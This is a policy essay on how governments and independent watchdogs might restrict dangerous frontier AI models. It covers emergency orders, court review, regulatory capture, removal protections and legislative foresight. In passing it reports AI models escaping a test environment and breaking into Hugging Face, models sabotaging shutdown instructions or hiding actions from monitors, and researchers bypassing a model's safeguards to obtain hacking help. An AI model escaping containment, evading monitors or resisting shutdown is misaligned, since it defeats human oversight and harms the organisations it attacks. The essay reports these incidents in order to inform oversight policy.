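In October the Commission confirmed that the companies it had questioned included OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's experimental models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market.

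If the companies successfully contest that reading, the EU could be unable to act on some of the most dangerous models until their developers release them. Even if the Commission wins, under its own reading it could act on a model still in testing only after the model had escaped.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce intervene earlier, because an emergency order could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. The bill's text sets out the procedure:

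1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means that a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage) is a present or impending risk. A verifier may have referred the case, but the Secretary can act without a referral.
2. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to respond or fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing.
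3. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. It can restrict all or part of the model's use and must say what would get it lifted.
4. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold one and reach a decision, and must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it.
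5. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must replace the provisional order with a final one, based on a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only by making a new finding on the facts as they then stand.
6. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, and then appeal. The order stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.
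7. The Secretary sends Congress a copy of each order within three days, and reports on the use of the power at least every six months.

An order would normally also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not escape it by slightly retraining the model and renaming it. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them. If the developer had already published the model's weights, or someone had stolen them, an order could not switch off the copies.

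The expiry dates are the best part of this design because officials who want to keep a model offline must keep giving reasons, whereas a permanent ban would leave the company to prove that the danger had passed. The company can also apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

The weakest part is that no court could examine the evidence until the Secretary issued a final order, although a company could argue at any time that the law itself was unconstitutional. A company might wait until day 31 for a decision if it asked for a hearing on the first day, or until day 40 if it took its full 10 days to ask. Until then it could appeal only to the Secretary who issued the order, or to a hearing officer the Secretary had chosen. The court could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, which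 is hard for a company to prove when the dispute depends on technical judgement.

The bill may change before Congress votes on it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Representative Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes.

### Anthropic's draft and the height of the bar

Under the version of Anthropic's leaked draft bill that Politico described on 16 October 2026, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the same Washington court to order a model's suspension. No other federal agency or official could stop a model's development, release or internal use. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a suspension would require a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion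 in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Critics thought nobody would ever meet this bar. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said the proposal reflected policies the company had openly advocated since June.

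The draft uses the same numbers as the FRONTIER Act, so they can't explain why it is weaker. Anthropic's list of causes is somewhat shorter, since the House bill also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight. The larger difference is who has to be persuaded before anything stops. Going to court first need not be slow, because judges can act within hours in an emergency. But a judge has no technical staff, and the government would have to prove its case when it knew least about the danger.

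Both standards also depend mostly on what "imminent" means. None of the year's known incidents killed 50 people or destroyed $1 billion of property, but an official needs to show only a risk of such harm. The Secretary could argue that a model able to break into Hugging Face unaided might soon do far more damage to a hospital network. The developer could reply that nobody had identified a particular attack about to happen. If courts accepted that reply, officials could not use the power in time to prevent most of the dangers that worry its supporters.

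The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, sets a lower threshold for intervention. The Secretary of Homeland Security could act if a model's unintended behaviour caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary could also respond to warning signs, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitors. The response would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell the company to limit access or reduce the model's computing power, and order a full shutdown only if that was not enough. The company would carry out the order itself, so it would have to build and maintain the means to do so.

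Warning signs are a better trigger than a death toll for a danger that may leave no second chance, but they are also much more common, and officials could use a minor episode as a pretext for using the power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government would probably be unable to use it quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do whatever the law requires and then stop competing on safety. His first objection is strong when an attack takes an hour, as some have, but weaker when a company has found a dangerous ability in a model and wants to keep selling it.

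### The June shutdown

The US government halted two frontier models in 2026 without any of these bills. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

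Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had shown the government the model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks.

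The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform hacking tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other models on sale could already do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. A White House official said anonymously that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

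The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the two sides negotiated these terms privately, so the next company has no guidance on how to avoid the same treatment. Allies had no say. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the EU had gained access to Mythos only days before losing it.

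Officials also had OpenAI limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved companies for two weeks. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the supposedly voluntary review of new models had become a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, not even the administration. He still thought the government's security concerns were serious and legitimate.

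The episode shows that a government can stop a model within hours. It is much harder to say whether this stop prevented any harm, because the government never published its evidence. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that officials could keep their tests secret but publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review. Export controls on encryption have long worked this way, using published technical thresholds alongside classified assessments.

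The FRONTIER Act might not have prevented the 19-day shutdown in June. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a president who gave another reason, such as keeping a valuable technology from foreigners, could argue that this rule did not apply. If the Secretary had used the emergency procedure instead, all 19 days could have passed before a court was allowed to examine the evidence.

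### Consumer law and private lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, is using an older power. According to CBS News, it confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

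The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as advertising safeguards that a company doesn't use. This power is less useful against a company that honestly describes a dangerous model, since it has deceived no customers and the likely victims may not be customers. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that the FTC also intends to pursue companies if it considers a model's ideological bias deceptive. An official could therefore use the same power to punish a chatbot's politics as well as a broken safety promise.

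Private groups can go to court without waiting for an agency to act. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reports. Their case relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the threat AI poses to humanity.

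A lawsuit can proceed even when the government favours the industry. But the nonprofits in this one are asking for more than any emergency order would provide, under a law that does not specify how dangerous a model must be before a court should stop it. A judge who agreed with them would have to invent the threshold, decide which models it covered and supervise the result.

### Acting too late or acting arbitrarily

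The June shutdown fits a wider pattern that Meyer and Sitaraman describe in *Presidential Regulation* (2025). Presidents increasingly regulate the economy directly, using powers over foreign affairs, national security and emergencies, instead of asking Congress to legislate or leaving the matter to an agency. They can skip the procedures that agencies must follow, and courts defer to them more. Meyer and Sitaraman find the resulting rules less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary regulation. Their examples involve presidents of both parties and include rules that President Biden imposed on AI developers.

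They blame the trend partly on deadlock in Congress, which makes it hard to condemn the June order outright. If officials sincerely believed that Fable 5 could help criminals attack hospitals or banks, they had no law designed for that threat. Their conduct afterwards is easier to criticise. According to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, has said that the government will probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". It is reasonable to demand that a company cooperate with a safety test, but the word could as easily mean sharing the government's politics or agreeing to sell to the army.

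In a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any such limits and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation no American company had received before. The digital rights group EFF calls the designation unconstitutional retaliation.

In August a federal court in California agreed that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to a later note by HSF Kramer.

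The government's security argument has some merit, since an army needs to know that a supplier cannot change its software during a war. But the argument fits poorly with the government's other conduct. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations, and the Commerce Department kept its agreement to test the company's models.

Officials should be able to suspend a model before they have proved their case, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, because a catastrophe may be irreversible and a mistaken suspension usually means losing only weeks of revenue and use. But that doesn't justify delaying judicial review for more than a month. Letting a court review a provisional order within a week, while the model stays switched off, would add little danger and make a politically motivated order much harder to sustain.

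## Keeping an overseer independent and competent

Courts can correct an overseer that acts unfairly, but they can do much less about one that fails to act. Its staff may have grown close to the companies they watch, or a minister may have told them to leave those companies alone, so an overseer needs independence from both industry and ministers. It must also answer to the public, since its decisions can keep a useful product off the market or allow a dangerous one onto it.

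An overseer needs expertise and independence from both government and industry, but these aims conflict. One funded by developers' fees can ignore a hostile finance minister but depends on the developers, while a tax-funded one has the opposite problem. Engineers who have worked at a frontier laboratory understand its models best, but they also have the most personal ties to its staff. A long fixed term helps an honest official resist a president, but it also protects an official who has come to share the industry's views, and voters can't correct that at the next election.

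In September 2026, Open Rights Group, a British privacy campaign, called for an AI watchdog independent of government and industry but accountable to parliament, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). Parliament is a reasonable choice because it includes the government's opponents, though the governing party usually has most of the votes.

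### Capture without bribery

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to five companies and costs 100 million consumers $1 each. Each company gains $20 million, which can pay for a lot of lobbying, while each consumer has too little at stake to fight the rule. Stigler's evidence included American limits on truck weights in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where they were less of a threat to the railways' business.

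An AI company might use this advantage to get weak rules, or strict ones that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Either could happen without anyone breaking the law.

In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that scholars diagnose capture too readily. They count regulation as captured only if it repeatedly favours the industry's interest over the public's, and the industry intended this and worked for it. They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, from weak capture, where the rules still do more good than harm. Abolishing a weakly captured regulator would therefore leave the public worse off.

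In the same book, the legal scholar James Kwak describes cultural capture, in which officials may adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, admire their success or meet them socially. An AI tester who talks to a laboratory's engineers every week could gradually come to share their view of which dangers serious people worry about. This could happen without anyone offering the tester anything, and the tester would probably deny that their views had changed.

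For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts about regulatory capture in American AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven mentioned the status that companies enjoy among officials, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others.

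That study is dated, because its interviews came before California's SB 53, the reorganisation of the US testing centre and the government's shutdown of Anthropic's models. It also measured how many experts named each channel, and the most noticed channels may not have the most effect. Newer evidence comes from Europe, where technical standards settle the details of the EU AI Act. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the 143 members of the committee drafting those standards came from companies or consultancies. Such committees need engineers, so the figure does not prove capture.

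### Appointment, fixed terms and removal

The EU AI Act requires the national authorities that police particular uses of AI to be independent and technically capable. Governments have considerable freedom in how they set up these authorities.

Poland's draft law of June 2025 would have created a commission with a well-protected chair. The lower house of parliament would appoint the chair with the upper house's consent, for a five-year term, and could remove the chair only for cause, such as misconduct. The rest of the commission would be less independent. Hajduk's *Unfinished Architecture?* explains that the chair would sit with two deputies and representatives of the existing competition, finance, telecommunications and broadcasting regulators. Those four representatives would hold a majority of the seven votes, and their own agencies might use AI systems that the commission had to investigate.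 The data protection authority, which has the most experience of defending individuals against software, would get no vote.

Ireland began from a weaker position because its AI office, as of October 2025, sat inside the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, and the country depends heavily on investment from American technology companies. An official in an enterprise ministry can know that a heavy fine on a large employer would be unwelcome, even without an improper order. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties told a parliamentary committee that the office should be a separate body with its own commissioner and budget, according to the Law Society Gazette's *AI office should be independent* (2025).

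The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi devised an index to compare such arrangements. First published in 2002, it scores a regulator from 0 to 1 on 21 features of its founding law. These cover the regulator's head and board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and staffing, and its power to regulate. On dismissal, for example, a regulator scores 0 if ministers can fire its head at will, 0.33 if the law does not mention dismissal, and 0.67 if the head can be removed only for reasons unrelated to policy.

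The index measures what statutes provide, but officials may behave differently. In *Shall the law set them free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop tested whether agencies with more independence in law also have more in practice. They used the turnover of agency heads as a sign of political control, because a head who leaves early or soon after a change of government has often come under pressure. Agencies with more legal independence did tend to have more in practice. The strength of the rule of law and the number of political actors who could block a change also mattered.

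Martino Maggetti found in *De facto independence after delegation* (2007) that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined about 700 senior appointments at European regulators and found that the more legal independence an agency had, the more likely governments were to appoint people with ties to their own parties. Ministers have more reason to appoint an ally when they cannot control the agency later.

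Together these studies suggest that protection from removal is worth having but is not enough on its own. Poland's plan for parliament to choose the chair is better than leaving the choice to one minister. Requiring a two-thirds vote would be better still, because the governing party would usually need votes from some of its opponents, though a divided parliament might then leave the post empty.

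### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed most of these protections from American regulators. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in March 2025 because her service did not fit his priorities. By statute, he could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he accused her of none of these.

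On 29 June 2026 the court ruled 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who can answer to voters for its use only if he can fire the people who exercise it. The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), executive power includes making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them on the government's behalf. A federal AI agency that licensed developers, fined them or blocked their models would almost certainly exercise that power. Congress could call such an agency independent and give its members seven-year terms, but the president could fire them at will.

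The ruling would also affect an industry-funded body like FINRA. Its staff would be private employees, but they would work under the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members the president can now very probably remove. The ruling changes little for the FRONTIER Act, which would place its new official inside the Commerce Department anyway.

On the same day, the court made one exception. In *Trump v. Cook* it upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, because of the bank's distinct history. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that this was in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, Talking Points Memo reports. Two fired members of the board that regulates credit unions have since asked an appeals court for similar protection, and the judges examined how far their agency's work overlaps with the central bank's, according to *DC Circ. Weighs Fed-Like Shield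 For Fired NCUA Members* (Foretek, 2026). An AI agency would struggle to make that argument because it would have neither the bank's role in monetary policy nor two centuries of history behind it.

Lower courts have little room to limit *Slaughter* to the FTC. In October the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Gwynne Wilcox, a fired member of the National Labor Relations Board, who had argued that her board worked more like a court. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* concludes that *Slaughter* clearly covers that board too.

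The majority has a serious argument that an official who can ban a product used by millions should answer to somebody those people elect. But a presidential election covers dozens of issues, and a voter who objects to how the government treated one AI company can't vote on that alone. Presidential control also makes it easier to reward cooperative companies and punish critics, which is the main worry about the government's treatment of Anthropic.

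Congress could still protect an overseer's independence by requiring several members to be present for a decision, or by requiring votes from both parties. It could also assign testing and publication to a body with no power over companies, because the court did not decide whether the president must be able to remove officials who exercise no executive power. The president cannot alone dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office, for example, who has a 15-year term. Such a body could report that a model was dangerous, but an official under the president would have to stop the model. State agencies could also act as overseers, since the federal Constitution's rules on presidential power do not bind California or New York.

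### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is the nearest American precedent for a watchdog that investigates and publishes but cannot give orders. It reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy and can see classified files. Congress set it up with five members, drawn from both parties, who serve six-year terms. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, has proposed it as a model for overseeing the government's use of AI in national security.

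The board was weak even before President Trump's second term. Only the chair worked full-time, and only one member had ever served a full six years. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, including one identified as a technologist, and its budget that year was $12.3 million. The programmes it oversaw had cost an estimated $175 billion in 2018, roughly 14,000 times the board's 2023 budget.

In early 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. Two of those removed, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* reports that the trial judge ruled for them in May, writing that unlimited power to fire members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee".

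An appeals court suspended that ruling on 1 July 2025. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (D.C. Circuit, 2025), the judges noted that the board's statute has no words limiting removal, and they refused to infer any because the board does not decide cases. Gilardi's index would give the board a third of a point for that silence, but in practice it did not protect the members. According to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), the members' lawyer returned to the court in November 2026 and argued that Congress had shown it meant to limit removal by moving the board out of the president's office and deleting a crucial clause from the statute.

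The board needs a quorum of three members to conduct official business. LeBlanc told Tech Policy Press that without a quorum it could no longer issue guidance or reports as a board. Its staff kept working under a policy that the full board had adopted in October 2024. Williams explained in a speech that this policy lets staff publish as long as one member remains. PCLOB's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* lists fewer than 30 employees and calls the year the most productive in the agency's history, although the board still had its quorum for the first few months.

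In April 2026 the staff published a report on Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. This collection sometimes picks up Americans' messages too. The staff concluded that the programme was valuable and compliance had improved. They also warned that FBI agents might now be searching the data for Americans too rarely. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of one member sympathetic to the administration.

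The report's conclusions may be partly right. FBI searches for Americans fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, which is consistent with better compliance. But readers can't tell whether a member from the other party would have disagreed, and the report came out weeks before the law was due to expire. An AI watchdog in the same position could keep publishing technically competent reports that nobody outside the government trusted.

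The board's experience also weakens the case for quorum rules. These rules let a president stop an agency's official work by firing members and not replacing them, though Congress might hope they would stop a president from running the agency through one loyal member.

### New names and directors at the AI institutes

The American and British testing institutes have even less legal protection than the privacy board, because neither has a statute that fixes its purpose. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, a month after the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lost its own director. This left both without a permanent head (Fortune, 2025).

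That June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's main government contact for testing. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reports that the department complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five priorities for the centre, including two on spreading American AI at home and abroad and one on tracking competition with China.

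The changes suited AI companies, but they do not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture without evidence that the companies caused them. An elected government had openly announced a different policy. The centre also kept testing models for dangerous abilities, so its technical work changed less than its new name suggests.

Its leadership has been unstable since. The administration dropped its plan to make Collin Burns director while he was going through the hiring process. Burns was a former Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI. In April 2026 the department instead chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). When Fall resigned in July, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Raman had been running NIST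 for only three weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

An overseer's right to publish may matter more than its director's job security. In a letter dated 26 June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Some secrecy about software flaws is reasonable, but a general ban would prevent customers and legislators from learning even that a model had failed a test. It would also prevent anyone from judging whether the testers were competent.

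A statute could make publication the default. For instance, it could require testers to release a short result within 60 days and let officials withhold specified technical details but not the conclusion. The privacy board already has a duty to publish as much as the protection of classified information allows. But some critics, including one of its own members, thought it did too little to get a report on a surveillance tool declassified, so the duty needs a deadline and someone with a reason to enforce it.

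Britain's institute went through a milder version of the same change. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on freedom of speech. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. The technology department therefore houses the body that tests Anthropic's models while also seeking the company's help with economic growth.

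Even so, the British institute has stayed productive, and in December 2026 it published evidence that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This fits Maggetti's finding that a body can act independently without much legal protection. But because the institute has little such protection, its freedom depends on the goodwill of ministers, who could end that freedom without asking Parliament.

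### Money, pay and the revolving door

Public funding is the simplest defence against industry influence, but each annual budget gives politicians a chance to punish an overseer. Ireland's human rights commission, which gained new duties under the AI Act, has asked for multi-year funding reserved for that work. A levy on developers can provide steady income if the law sets the rate and a company cannot reduce its payment by complaining.

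Fines are a poor source of funding for an overseer. An early version of the Polish plan would have let the AI commission keep the fines it collected. Hajduk notes that this would have encouraged it to fine companies when another remedy might have worked better. The June 2025 draft sent the money to the state budget instead. This removed the conflict of interest but left the commission without an assured income.

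Even a generous budget may not buy enough expertise. The top of the ordinary US federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, and senior researchers at frontier laboratories can earn several times that. The Brennan Center recommends the special salary rates that federal agencies can already use for some technical staff, as well as full-time board members and a committee of outside technical experts. Britain's institute already advertises technical jobs at up to about £145,000, well above normal civil service pay. Some people will accept less money for work they think is important, but an overseer that relies on this will keep losing staff when they have children or want to buy a house.

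Staff who leave an overseer often go to the companies they used to examine. Economists have found evidence that this "revolving door" can harm or help enforcement. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who later joined law firms defending the agency's targets had generally been tougher enforcers. Lawyers can show future employers their skill by winning hard cases, while patent examiners gain favor with firms mostly by granting their applications.

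The prospect of a later job with a developer could make AI testers either more diligent or more lenient. Finding a dangerous flaw that the developer missed shows future employers a tester's skill, so the revolving door may do little harm to technical testing. It is more worrying for officials who decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because employers cannot easily tell whether those judgements were skilful. It would make sense to bar these officials from joining a developer for a year after they leave, with the government paying their salaries during that time. Extending the ban to every junior engineer would mainly discourage applications.

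A complete ban on hiring from industry would be worse. Burns's work at two frontier laboratories gave him a conflict of interest but also made him unusually qualified. The government could have barred him from decisions about Anthropic and made him sell any shares in it. That would have been awkward at a centre with so few companies to test, but better than having the director leave after three months.

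### Separating standards from testing, and tying money to access

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, three former officials and technology policy specialists proposed a more complete set of safeguards. They start from FINRA's rule that public governors make up a majority of its board, and they warn of "composition drift", in which public members' interests can change over time until the board no longer serves the public, even though it still meets the rule.

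Their main proposal is to divide the work among a neutrally funded standards group, industry-funded testing tools and separate testers. The testers would be institutions with a record of public service, perhaps RAND, which has experience with classified research, paired with the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil rights.

Having separate organisations set the standards and run the tests would stop a tester from lowering the pass mark to please a client, which is the most obvious danger when one organisation does everything. The division between tools and standards is less secure. If companies paid for excellent tools to measure hacking and poor ones to measure deception, a strict standard on deception would be hard to apply, whoever wrote it. The people running the tests will also usually be the first to notice when a test is out of date, so the standards group would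 have to take their advice without letting them set the pass mark.

Neutral funding is also hard to find. Government funding would expose the standards group to the pressures that changed CAISI, and many foundations interested in AI got their wealth from technology companies. Several funders with different interests would be safer than one, particularly if they paid for five years in advance.

The other main proposal would tie funding to access. Each company would sign a multi-year agreement to provide both money and access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Access to internal models would be an improvement, as the Medicare breach showed.

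Tying an evaluator's funding to its access could make a dispute more damaging. Suppose a developer pays $10 million a year and the evaluator reports that its newest model is dangerous. If the developer cancels the agreement, it saves $10 million a year, while the evaluator loses both its funding and its access to the model. Paying all $50 million into a trust at the start of a five-year agreement would let the evaluator keep its staff, but it still could not examine the next model. A developer expecting to earn $40 million from releasing that model a month early might willingly give up the money left in the trust.

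A contract can make a company's withdrawal public and somewhat expensive, but only a law can compel the company to open its models to testers it dislikes. The EU's AI Office can compel this access. In the United States, federal officials would have to enforce any such law against a company that refused, and after *Slaughter* the president could fire the people in charge of enforcement.

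## How parliaments study the future

A regulator can enforce only the duties that legislators have thought to write into law. California's legislators anticipated that a model might deceive its developer, but their law probably did not require OpenAI to report an agent that broke into a foreign government's website without hurting anyone. Legislative foresight is meant to find such gaps before a law passes. Some parliaments give this work to a committee of members and others to a staff of scientists. Many leave it to temporary panels and informal groups.

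### How a foresight study works

A study often begins with horizon scanning, a search for early signs of change that legislators may have to deal with later. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), whose researchers advise both Houses, ran a scan in early 2024. *Horizon Scan 2024* (2024) reports that POST asked parliamentary staff and experts at more than 60 universities and colleges which issues were likely to matter in the next two to five years. They suggested 2,903 topics. POST sorted these into 12 groups and used AI to cluster each group into ten themes. Parliamentary staff checked the results, and outside researchers reviewed the short articles based on them.

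POST used AI to consult far more people than its staff could otherwise have managed. But clustering thousands of suggestions favours concerns that many experts share, and an unusual warning from two specialists could be lost in a broad theme.

The next step is to work out where the early signs could lead, often by writing scenarios, which are detailed accounts of several possible futures. Legislators then question experts, officials and companies, and sometimes invite the public to comment. Finally, they publish a report and try to get the government to reply, because a report that needs no reply is easy to ignore. By convention, the British government replies to a select committee's report within two months, but it doesn't have to reply to a POST briefing.

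### Forecasts, scenarios and a clause in a bill

A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen. For example, if the 27-hour time horizon that METR reported for the best public models in November 2026 kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 270 hours a year later. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach about 90 hours.

A scenario describes something that could happen, not necessarily something that will. Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, first wrote a set of AI scenarios in 2023. Its staff chose five important uncertainties, such as how capable and how controllable AI would be, and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative of the remaining 13.

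The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates an earlier set of scenarios. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and existing safeguards contain most harms. In "Open Frontier", progress also slows, but AI is widely available and security measures struggle. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work, and developers neglect safety as they race each other.

Suppose a bill requires a developer to let an approved tester examine a new model at least 30 days before offering it to the public. This clause would work well enough in Slow Burn. In Take-Off, a company might use its best model for months to build the next one without offering either to the public, so the testing requirement would never apply. The drafters could fix this by adding "or using it in the developer's own research". This addition could matter a great deal if progress didn't slow, with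 little downside otherwise.

Scenarios expose only the gaps that somebody thinks to look for. The amended clause, for example, would still not cover an internal test like the one that led to the Medicare breach. The Government Office for Science also gives no probabilities for its scenarios, so a legislator can't tell how much effort to put into preparing for Take-Off. Foresight can also be slow. The office developed its first set of scenarios in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025.

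### Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, has the oldest and best-known committee of this kind. Two members with backgrounds in technology, Martti Tiuri and Eero Paloheimo, led the campaign for it. Paloheimo collected signatures from a record 167 of the 200 members for a motion on the subject. Senior politicians and officials objected that existing committees could study the future and that a new one might interfere with their work. But the Soviet Union had just collapsed, Finland was in its worst recession, and many members wanted the country to think further ahead.

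Paloheimo wanted the constitution to oblige every government to report on long-term challenges, but the Eduskunta, Finland's parliament, agreed only to a resolution. The government issued its first report on the future in 1993, and parliament set up a temporary committee to reply. Parliament made the committee permanent in 2000, against the advice of its constitutional law committee.

The committee's 17 members prepare the Eduskunta's reply to the government's report, advise other committees, assess new technology and choose their own projects, on subjects from nanotechnology to local democracy. They do not normally examine bills. Party discipline is weak, and the committee's meetings resemble academic seminars.

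In April 2021 members of the Finnish committee talked with two characters created with GPT-3, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, according to *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*. They had therefore noticed generative AI in the same month that the European Commission left it out of its draft AI Act. But they had invited the characters to discuss the United Nations' development goals, and the committee had no formal part in writing the draft.

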